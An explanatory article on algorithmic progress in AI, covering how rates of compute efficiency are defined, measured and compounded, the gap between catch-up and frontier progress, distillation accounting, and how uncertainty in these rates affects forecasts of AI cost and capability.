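# Algorithmic progress as a source of uncertainty in forecasts of AI cost and capability

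## Compute, algorithms and the arithmetic of an AI forecast

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed capability. It happens as developers find better ways to design and train models and prepare better training data. Some researchers prefer the name software progress, because better data may account for much of the gain. Forecasters care about the rate because many AI forecasts start from computation. They estimate how much of it developers will be able to buy, how well developers will use it, and what the resulting systems could do.

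The rate is also the least certain part of that calculation. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks trends in AI, gathers the published estimates for language models. Including their error bars, the estimates range from a factor of about 1.1 a year to a factor of about 300. Each year, developers would need roughly a tenth less compute for the same result at the low end, and about a three-hundredth as much at the high end.

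### Training compute and inference compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) that together turn an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds in examples, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. Researchers count the work in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP spent to produce a model. For language models Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use a standard approximation:

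C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Inference compute is the FLOP used each time someone runs the finished model. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, treats training as a fixed cost, because a developer pays for it once and can then copy the weights to any number of machines. Inference is a recurring cost that grows with use. A forecast of what AI systems will be able to do can rely mostly on training compute, but an estimate of what their work will cost also needs inference compute.

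Training compute and inference compute can partly substitute for each other. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, spend more compute on each question and do better on hard ones. *GATE* represents this by multiplying training compute by ι^(1/m), where ι is the factor by which inference compute rises and m lies between about 1 and 2. With m = 2, a hundredfold increase in inference compute is worth a tenfold increase in training compute. But most individual techniques can shift only one or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute between training and inference, and combinations of techniques rarely shift more than a few. Beyond that, a developer has to train a bigger or better model.

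### Three factors that multiply

A compute-based forecast begins with money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two conversions: the price-performance of hardware turns dollars into FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency turns FLOP into performance. If forecasters express algorithmic efficiency as a multiplier on FLOP, the whole chain becomes a product:

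effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

For the middle term, *GATE*'s benchmark is Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip when the model appeared in March 2025. The chip costs about $30,000 and performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or 3 × 10²² a year, which is roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar. Large clusters provide less compute per dollar because they also need cooling, power, fast networks and specialised staff.

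According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to Epoch AI's separate figure for training compute, which has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. The periods differ, so this is only a rough check. Multiplying again by algorithmic progress gives the growth in effective compute, which is about 16-fold a year if algorithms improve 3-fold a year and about 52-fold if they improve 10-fold.

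An older case shows the same multiplication in actual prices. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of more than 200-fold. They also report that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, while the compute needed for that accuracy halved about every nine months. Over four years, the hardware trend yields a factor of 4 and the algorithmic trend a factor of about 40. Multiplied together, they give a fall of about 160-fold, which is close to the observed fall and comes mostly from algorithms.

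Algorithmic gains also spread faster than hardware gains. A better training method raises the output of every chip a developer already owns, while a better chip helps only those who buy it. *GATE* therefore applies software improvements to the entire stock of compute and hardware improvements only to new purchases.

### Putting a number on a better method

Researchers compare two methods by asking how much compute each would need to do equally well. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the answer the compute-equivalent gain. They start from a model that a developer has trained with compute C and without the improvement, and record its performance. They then take the performance of a model that has the improvement and the same C. Next they estimate the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to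 reach the better result, and finally they divide:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If the old method would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5. The definition requires each model to use its compute as efficiently as possible, because otherwise some of the apparent gain could come from a badly planned baseline.

Among other cases, Davidson and colleagues examine Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters whose developers taught it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times more compute to train, so they conclude that learning to use tools improved Toolformer's results on those tests as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The estimate does not apply to Toolformer's performance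 in general, because extra training compute tends to help with nearly every task, while a tool such as a calculator helps with a much narrower range.

A gain may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new method needs only C / f(C) to match its performance. Any single multiplier is the value of f at one level of compute. A forecaster who measures the gain on a small model and applies it to a large one assumes that f is constant.

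With a gain in hand, effective compute has a simple definition:

effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × physical compute

The gain here is the total increase in efficiency since a reference date. If methods have become 10 times more efficient since 2024, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP today counts as 10²⁷ FLOP at 2024 efficiency.

### Cheaper or better

A developer can use the same algorithmic gain in two ways. Suppose it trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP last year and methods have since improved tenfold. It can now rebuild that model with 10²⁵ FLOP, or use 10²⁶ FLOP again and get a model that would have taken 10²⁷ with the old methods. Pilz and colleagues call the first the access effect, because more people can afford an existing capability, and the second the performance effect.

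The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would cut the cost of reaching the same capability to $50 million, even if chips got no cheaper. A company that still spent $500 million would get a better model instead of saving money. The cost of a given capability can therefore fall while costs at the frontier rise.

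An algorithmic gain usually both reduces the compute needed for an existing capability and increases what a developer can achieve with a given amount of compute. Distillation is an exception. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model picks up much of the larger one's ability for a fraction of the compute. Because the larger model has to exist first, Epoch AI's post points out, a developer whose biggest model took 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use distillation to get a more capable model from another 10²⁵ FLOP. An estimate of algorithmic progress that includes distilled models will therefore describe how much compute old capabilities require better than how quickly new ones arrive. Measurements of the two effects also differ whenever the gain varies with scale, since one compares the methods at last year's level of performance and the other at a higher level.

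### Yearly factors, halving times and orders of magnitude

Published rates come in three units. The yearly factor, g, is the number of times less compute a fixed capability needs after one year. The halving time is the time in which the compute needed falls by half. Orders of magnitude a year count the factors of ten. The conversions are:

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

orders of magnitude a year = log₁₀ g

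A halving time of T months converts back to an annual growth factor of g = 2^(12/T). Percentages cause confusion because growth of 200% a year means a factor of 3, not 2.

| Yearly factor | Halving time | Orders of magnitude a year | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.3 years | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 12 months | 0.30 | 32 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 243 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 100,000 |
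| 50 | 2.1 months | 1.70 | about 312 million |
| 300 | 1.5 months | 2.48 | about 2.4 trillion |

When two trends act together, their yearly factors multiply and their orders of magnitude add. Doubling times combine through their reciprocals:

1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂

Ho and colleagues use this rule to combine gains in parameter efficiency and data efficiency. It also works for compute and algorithms. If training compute doubles every 5.2 months and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every 7.6 months, effective compute doubles about every 3.1 months.

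The choice of unit affects how uncertain an estimate looks. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That interval is equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times, which still seems tolerable. Over five years, though, the range widens to between about 20 and about 4,100 times.

### What five years of compounding does

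The Epoch AI post's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress is around 10 times a year, with an 80% credible interval of 2 to 50. Two forecasters at opposite ends of that interval would differ by a factor of 25 after one year and, if each held the rate constant, by a factor of nearly ten million after five, because each year's gain multiplies the earlier ones. The physical compute used in training runs, growing at 5 times a year, would increase about 3,000-fold over the same five years. The gap between the two algorithmic forecasts is therefore thousands of times larger than the projected growth from hardware and spending.

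Even careful writers can make mistakes when compounding annual gains. Bengio and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves by 2 to 6 times a year. They write that progress at the upper bound could let developers match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But improving 6 times a year over the four years from their report to 2030 would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300. A hundredfold reduction in that time requires a gain of only a little over 3 times a year, near the middle of their range.

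The researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 forecast, "bio anchors", underestimated algorithmic progress. It estimated when developers would have enough compute to train a transformative AI system. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that she came close on willingness to spend and FLOP per dollar. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the review gives a later estimate of 200%. She had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Over five years, her rate compounds to a gain of less than 4 times, and the later estimate to a gain of 243 times.

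Three questions follow: why the rate of algorithmic progress is so hard to know, even for past years; how forecasters handle this uncertainty; and how far it moves the date of cost parity, when an AI system can do a task to the required standard for what a human would charge. The table alone is not enough to answer the third, because forecasters find the date by dividing the remaining distance, in orders of magnitude, by the orders of magnitude gained each year. A ten-million-fold disagreement about effective compute may therefore move the date by only a few years.

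## What is counted as algorithmic progress

Published rates of algorithmic progress differ partly because researchers count different things. Some count only changes to the model and its training method, while others also include better training data. Some measure how quickly other developers can match last year's best model, and others measure how quickly the best model improves. When a small model learns from a larger one, many accounts leave out the larger model's compute.

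### Methods and data

Many forecasters treat any improvement that growth in compute does not explain as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of this improvement comes from better data. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, with Qwen3, a family of models Alibaba released in 2025. He says that their architecture and training setup are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better, and that no realistic amount of extra compute spent on Llama 2's data would close the gap. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on a larger collection that included huge amounts of synthetic (machine-written) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, all similar to what benchmarks test.

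Millidge likens this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child whose whole upbringing prepares them for an exam will beat an equally gifted child who has never seen one. He suspects that Llama 2 still does better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. The size of the gain therefore depends on which tasks count as capability.

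Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he could tell, from large AI developers. None of that spending appears in a count of FLOP. He accepts that methods have improved too, and gives most credit to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, though this also depends on having good problems. He describes his evidence as "theoretically just vibes" and proposes training models with an old and a new recipe on old and new data, using the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

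In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment of this type. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one public model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and other training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from a far larger web crawl, which its makers filtered with a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

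Patel and Han trained models on combinations of these datasets and recipes at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, looking for the best balance between parameters and tokens at each. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. They could not use the usual measure, prediction error on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different kinds of text. They then calculated how much less compute a newer dataset or recipe needed to match the score of the 2019 one. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, or about 1.5 per year, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7, or about 1.2 per year.

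Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and dataset directly with the 2025 pair and found a gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15-fold. If the recipe and data gains were fully independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. Patel and Han still consider the two sources mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores at one budget. The compute figures suggest more overlap, unless noise in the scores accounts for the difference. Either way, it would be wrong to treat the product of the two gains as total progress.

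The experiment's biggest limitation is its scale. Its largest compute budget was about 50 million times smaller than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and Patel and Han give two reasons why data may matter less in big models. Junk text does more harm to a small model, because it has little capacity. And many improvements in method mainly make very large runs possible, by keeping training stable or saving memory, so they bring little benefit in a small run. The results also depend on the choice of test. Models trained on The Pile, a dataset that includes code, scientific papers and legal opinions, did worse on these English multiple-choice questions than models trained on the much smaller OpenWebText, but they might well do better on a coding benchmark.

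The experiment also covers only pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns to predict text, whereas many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning afterwards. Most of Patel and Han's datasets are different selections from the same web crawl, so they did not test synthetic text or material written by paid experts, which Millidge's argument relies on heavily. The results therefore support his claim about filtering, at small scale, but leave his larger claim open.

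A comparison of training costs gives a similar split, though on weaker evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by a self-described non-expert, compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small language model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs about $73. The essay divides this 600-fold fall into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering optimisations and 8 for better data. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, so they show only that the explanation is possible.

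Studies that measure progress by prediction error can attribute it to quite different causes. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, trace most of it to two changes in method. Their disagreement with Millidge is smaller than it looks, because training on thousands of synthetic mathematics problems may greatly improve a model's score on a mathematics benchmark while hardly changing how well it predicts ordinary web text.

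Engineering improvements are also hard to classify. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, but only 40% after it buys many more chips. If its engineers bring the figure back to 60%, training becomes 1.5 times more efficient, and the company may record this as algorithmic progress. A forecaster who includes that progress and also assumes that the new chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed would count the same gain twice.

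A forecast of cost or general ability depends on whether a saving in training compute comes from data or from methods, because data costs money and the saving may apply only to the tasks that the data covers. The distinction makes no difference to a forecast of training compute alone.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, and it produces the access effect. Researchers can measure it fairly directly from the release dates, benchmark scores and estimated training compute of later models that reach the same capability. Progress at the frontier, which produces the performance effect, is harder to measure. It requires a comparison with frontier-scale models trained using outdated methods, which no developer pays to build. Researchers usually train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

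Catch-up may well be faster because the later developer knows the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can often train on the leading model's outputs.

Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, set out to measure catch-up alone. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released between 2023 and 2025 with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. He set a threshold at every fifth point of the index. For each threshold, he selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The line's slope gives the rate of catch-up at that level.

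The median across the thresholds was 16 times a year. The mean, weighted toward the thresholds Scher trusted more, was 57, which he rounds to 60. Both are far above the 3 times a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining up to 2023. But the individual slopes ranged from about 2 times a year to about 30,000. The highest came from the threshold at a score of 45, and leaving it out would lower the weighted mean to about 25. The lowest is based on two models that came out five weeks apart.

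As a check, Scher compared two models from the same developer. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and performed better. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 57-fold a year, an 11-fold reduction should take about seven months, so this pair fits the higher estimate.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments on the study that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Many people believe that both models' developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, a later model that matches Grok 3 with much less compute may reflect Grok 3's inefficiency more than progress in the field. Shah suggested separate estimates for catching up with models like these and for catching up with the leading models from OpenAI,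 Anthropic and Google.

Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his claim about the two models was wrong, but he still thought the change was large for so few data points. He also still considered the method unreliable because its results varied widely.

His underlying worry still has some merit, and Scher's own discussion of limitations contains a good example. Grok 3 was the first model in his data to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. The drop reflects a difference between two companies, not the invention of a far more efficient training method in that week. A line fitted to the models that used the least compute cannot separate such differences from improvement over time.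 Gaps in the data make this worse. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute, but Scher left it out because he had no good compute estimate for it. Including it could have made the slope less steep.

Two further problems inflate the estimate. Developers increasingly train models to do well on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and test questions can leak into training data. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, and the extra inference compute offsets part of the saving in training compute. Scher accepts both points but thinks inference costs are usually too small to matter when the concern is catastrophic misuse. Shah replied that they do matter for economically useful work.

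After weighing these problems, Scher settled on about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Shah agreed that 3 is too low for catch-up. They disagree far more about how much the method can prove than about what is likely to happen. Both forecast the least training compute a model would need to score 65 in September 2026, starting from 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier. Scher's central figure implied a 20-fold fall, and Shah's implied a fall of about 13-fold.

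### Compute that moves to a teacher

Distillation is one reason catch-up can be so fast. A larger model, the "teacher", assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, and a smaller "student" learns to reproduce those probabilities. They carry more information than the text alone because they also show which other tokens were plausible. With synthetic data, the teacher writes the text that the student trains on.

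Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out the full bill, including the teacher's share. With C ≈ 6ND for training, and about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token when a model only runs, their formula becomes:

total compute ≈ 6NₛDₛ + 2NₜDₛ + 6NₜDₜ

Here Nₛ and Nₜ are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, Dₛ is the number of tokens the student learns from, and Dₜ is the number the teacher learned from. The terms cover training the student, producing the teacher's outputs, and training the teacher.

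Suppose a teacher model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A student model with 10 billion parameters is trained on 1 trillion tokens of the teacher's output and matches the teacher on some test. Training the student took 6 × 10²² FLOP, so it appears 100 times more efficient. Counting the 2 × 10²³ FLOP used to generate the teacher's outputs reduces the advantage to 23 times. Adding the teacher's own training brings the total to 6.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the teacher alone. If the developer trains ten such students and divides the teacher's training compute among them, each student takes about 7 times less compute than the teacher. The measured gain from distillation therefore ranges from 100 to slightly below 1, depending on how much of the teacher's compute is counted.

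Busbridge and colleagues trained student and teacher models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters to find out when distillation outperforms ordinary training. Up to a certain amount of compute, it does so if a good teacher already exists or will have other uses. If a developer has to train a teacher only to produce one student, training the small model directly is better. Much of the saving from distillation therefore comes from reusing the teacher. With enough data or compute, ordinary training always catches up.

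DistilBERT, an early and much-cited case, shows how easily the accounts go wrong. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) compressed Google's language model BERT from 110 million parameters to 66 million. DistilBERT scored 77.0 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, against 79.5 for BERT, or 97% of BERT's score. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, training DistilBERT took only 3% of BERT's training compute, which Epoch AI later described as a saving of thirty to forty times.

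Sanh and colleagues do not give the 3% figure. They trained DistilBERT on 8 graphics processors for about 90 hours, or 720 processor-hours, and do not say how much compute BERT's training took. They compare DistilBERT's training compute only with that of RoBERTa, a later model trained on 1,024 processors of the same type for a day, or 24,576 processor-hours. DistilBERT used 2.9% as much, so the 3% may well come from a comparison with RoBERTa, not BERT.

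Even a correct percentage would leave out most of BERT's contribution to DistilBERT. DistilBERT learned from BERT's outputs, and it also started with a copy of every second layer of BERT's network. When Sanh and colleagues started it from random weights instead, its GLUE score fell by 3.7 points, more than when they removed any single part of the training objective. A count of DistilBERT's own processor-hours omits the BERT training that produced the copied weights.

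Regulators who set rules based on training compute also have to decide whether to count a teacher model's compute toward its student's total. Epoch AI notes that policies typically count only the student's training run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the teacher's compute as well, as the European Commission's draft guidelines on general-purpose AI do.

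Scher argues that measurements of catch-up should include distilled models. Developers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can, so a forecast of how capabilities spread should account for distillation. He adds that this depends on access, which a leading company can restrict. Developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation, so it is hard to exclude distilled models or to tell how much of the measured rate comes from them. Epoch AI points out that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress, which is evidence against distillation being the whole explanation, unless those studies failed to exclude many distilled models.

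Frontier models may also rely on distillation. Epoch AI sees some chance that OpenAI trained o3, a leading model of its time, partly on outputs from the larger GPT-4.5.

### Which rate answers which question

Forecasting when a model will first reach a new capability requires the rate of progress at the frontier. That rate should include gains from better data as well as better methods, but not savings that exist only because a more capable model came first. If the leading developer uses a teacher model, the total should include the teacher's compute. Using a catch-up rate instead of the frontier rate can badly distort the forecast. If training compute grows 5 times a year, algorithmic progress of 3 times a year raises effective compute 225-fold in two years, while Scher's figure of 20 times a year raises it 10,000-fold.

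The catch-up rate is the right one for forecasting how soon many others can build a copy. Such a forecast can reasonably count only the student's compute and the cost of the teacher's outputs, as long as the copier can get those outputs. If the compute needed for an existing capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, it takes about 25 months to fall tenfold. At a factor of 20 a year, it takes about 9 months. A policy that relies on only a few companies being able to afford a dangerous capability would have far less time at the faster rate.

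Neither rate measures the cost of running a model, which depends on the price of each token and the number of tokens a task takes. The newer of the two Qwen models took about an eleventh of the training compute of the older one, but it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis benchmarks, against 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that this cost roughly $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one. An estimate of cost parity therefore needs the frontier rate, to estimate when a model can first do the job, and a separate estimate of what that model, or a cheaper copy of it, costs per completed task.

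## Estimates of the past rate and their errors

Researchers estimate the efficiency of training methods indirectly, from how much compute each model's training took, how well the model performs and when it came out. Algorithmic progress is the improvement in performance that remains after they account for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it with total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that remains after economists account for additional labour and capital. Any error in the compute figures, the performance scores or the assumed relationship between them therefore affects the estimated rate.

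Researchers estimate the past rate of algorithmic progress either by tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed score or by fitting a statistical model that predicts performance from compute and time.

### Tracking the least compute for a fixed score

Scher's catch-up estimate of about 20-fold a year came from fitting a line to the models that reached a chosen score with less compute than any earlier model.

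Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, re-implemented popular open-source models and counted the compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. Between 2012 and 2019, the least compute needed fell 44-fold, which is a halving about every 16 months, or a factor of about 1.7 a year.

Even this fairly clean measurement depends on its starting point. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes through the training images, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead. An inefficient first model makes later progress look faster. Shah had the same worry about Grok 3.

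The estimate also depends on the target chosen. In their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues relied mainly on a statistical model, but as a check they also tracked the compute needed to match three specific models. It halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2, every 6.9 months for DeepMind's larger model Gopher, and every 14.9 months for Nvidia's Megatron-LM. These rates are equivalent to yearly reductions by factors of 4.1, 3.3 and 1.7.

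The choice of sample also affects the estimate. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Among ten major developers, the least compute that reached a score of 15% (after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold. When they added smaller developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. If each fall took about two years, the yearly factors are about 7 and 90. The minimum is sensitive to the sample because a single unusually efficient model, or a single wrong compute figure, can set it.

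### Fitting a model of performance

A statistical model uses all the data instead of only the record holders. The researcher writes a formula that predicts performance from compute and date, then finds the constants that fit best. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did this for ImageNet and found that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That is a factor of 2.5 per year, with an interval of 1.4 to 8, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 1.7.

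Ho and colleagues extended the approach to language models. They measure performance by loss, a model's prediction error on a text. They start from a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, and the other letters are constants. The next step is to let each parameter and each token count for more as methods improve:

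effective N = N × e^(α′t)

effective D = D × e^(β′t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so compute efficiency grows by a factor of e^(α′ + β′) each year.

The fit does not produce α′ and β′ directly. It estimates how quickly loss falls with time when N and D stay the same, and how quickly it falls when N or D grows. Dividing the effect of time by the effect of size gives the growth in efficiency. For data:

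β′ = β_year / β

With the published constants, β′ is 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.90 and α′ is 0.004 / 0.068 = 0.06. Their sum is 0.96, which gives a yearly factor of e^0.96 ≈ 2.6.

Ho and colleagues used the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on two collections of Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older standard text. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred version, which omits E, gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3).

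That interval assumes the formula is right. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten versions of the formula that predicted best, the median barely moved, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, equivalent to a factor of 1.6 to 256 a year. Epoch AI now lists the study at 3 times a year with an interval of 1.5 to 64, calculated from updated data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), which pools several estimates, still uses the original, narrower interval, and the range of 2 to 6 times a year in Bengio and colleagues appears to be the same interval, rounded.

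The fit also leaves two puzzles. Almost all of the gain appears as better use of data, yet only the combined rate is statistically significant, not the data term or the parameter term on its own. If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They note that few early researchers would have trained a model large enough to show such a gain. The gain may also vary with the size of the training run, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest.

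### Several answers from one dataset

Long-run studies of language models have relied on loss partly because a benchmark cannot show further improvement once the best models score close to 100%, which now tends to happen within a year or two of its release. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by putting many benchmarks on one scale. It assigns each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%, and the prediction rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. Scores from models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one make it possible to place the two on the same scale. The dataset holds 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

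They then relate capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability rises for a given proportional increase in compute. Better software raises b. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

k is hard to estimate because compute and algorithms have improved together, so a line fitted through all models mixes their effects. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe, where compute varies but software does not. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among models that set a new capability record, excluding those known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. The resulting rate is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year. Of all the published estimates, this one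 comes closest to measuring the frontier rate, because it follows record-setting models and tries to exclude savings from distillation.

But k is in the denominator of an exponent, so small differences in k greatly change the estimated rate. LLaMA 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4× per year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20× per year. Including the uncertainty for each family widens the range to between 1× and 50× per year. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it.

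They also tried other ways of analysing the same data:

- Estimating k from all the models at once gave 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.5. They consider this biased downward, because the line credits compute with some of the gains from better software.
- An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20 times a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. It has trouble separating two causes that rose together.
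- Tracking the least compute within ten narrow bands of capability gave a median of 10 times a year and a range of 2 to 400. The two highest results, 300 and 400, came from overlapping bands, so they are not independent.

The central estimates therefore differ by a factor of more than seven before anyone questions the data.

### Gaps and distortions in the data

Leading companies often do not disclose training compute, so researchers have to estimate it. Mertens and colleagues' data probably contain an error from such an estimate. They report that training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between their best early model, Llama 2 70B, and their best late one, GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4.5 would then have taken about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. If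 that figure is too high, GPT-4.5 looks less efficient than it is, and they do find that it compares poorly with OpenAI's other models. An eightfold error at one end of a two-year comparison multiplies or divides the estimated yearly factor by 2.8.

Small samples make such errors worse. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around 5 times less training compute. If that gain were repeated every month, the yearly gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million times. Ho, Denain and colleagues give this example as a warning. The gap probably reflects a difference between the two companies, as with Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

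Ho, Denain and colleagues also tested whether training for benchmarks distorts the results. They compared recent benchmarks on which at least one of eight leading developers had published a score with recent benchmarks on which none had. Estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the frontier's rate of about 0.55 units a year, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but a developer can train models on a type of question without publishing a score on a particular test, and that training would raise results in both groups.

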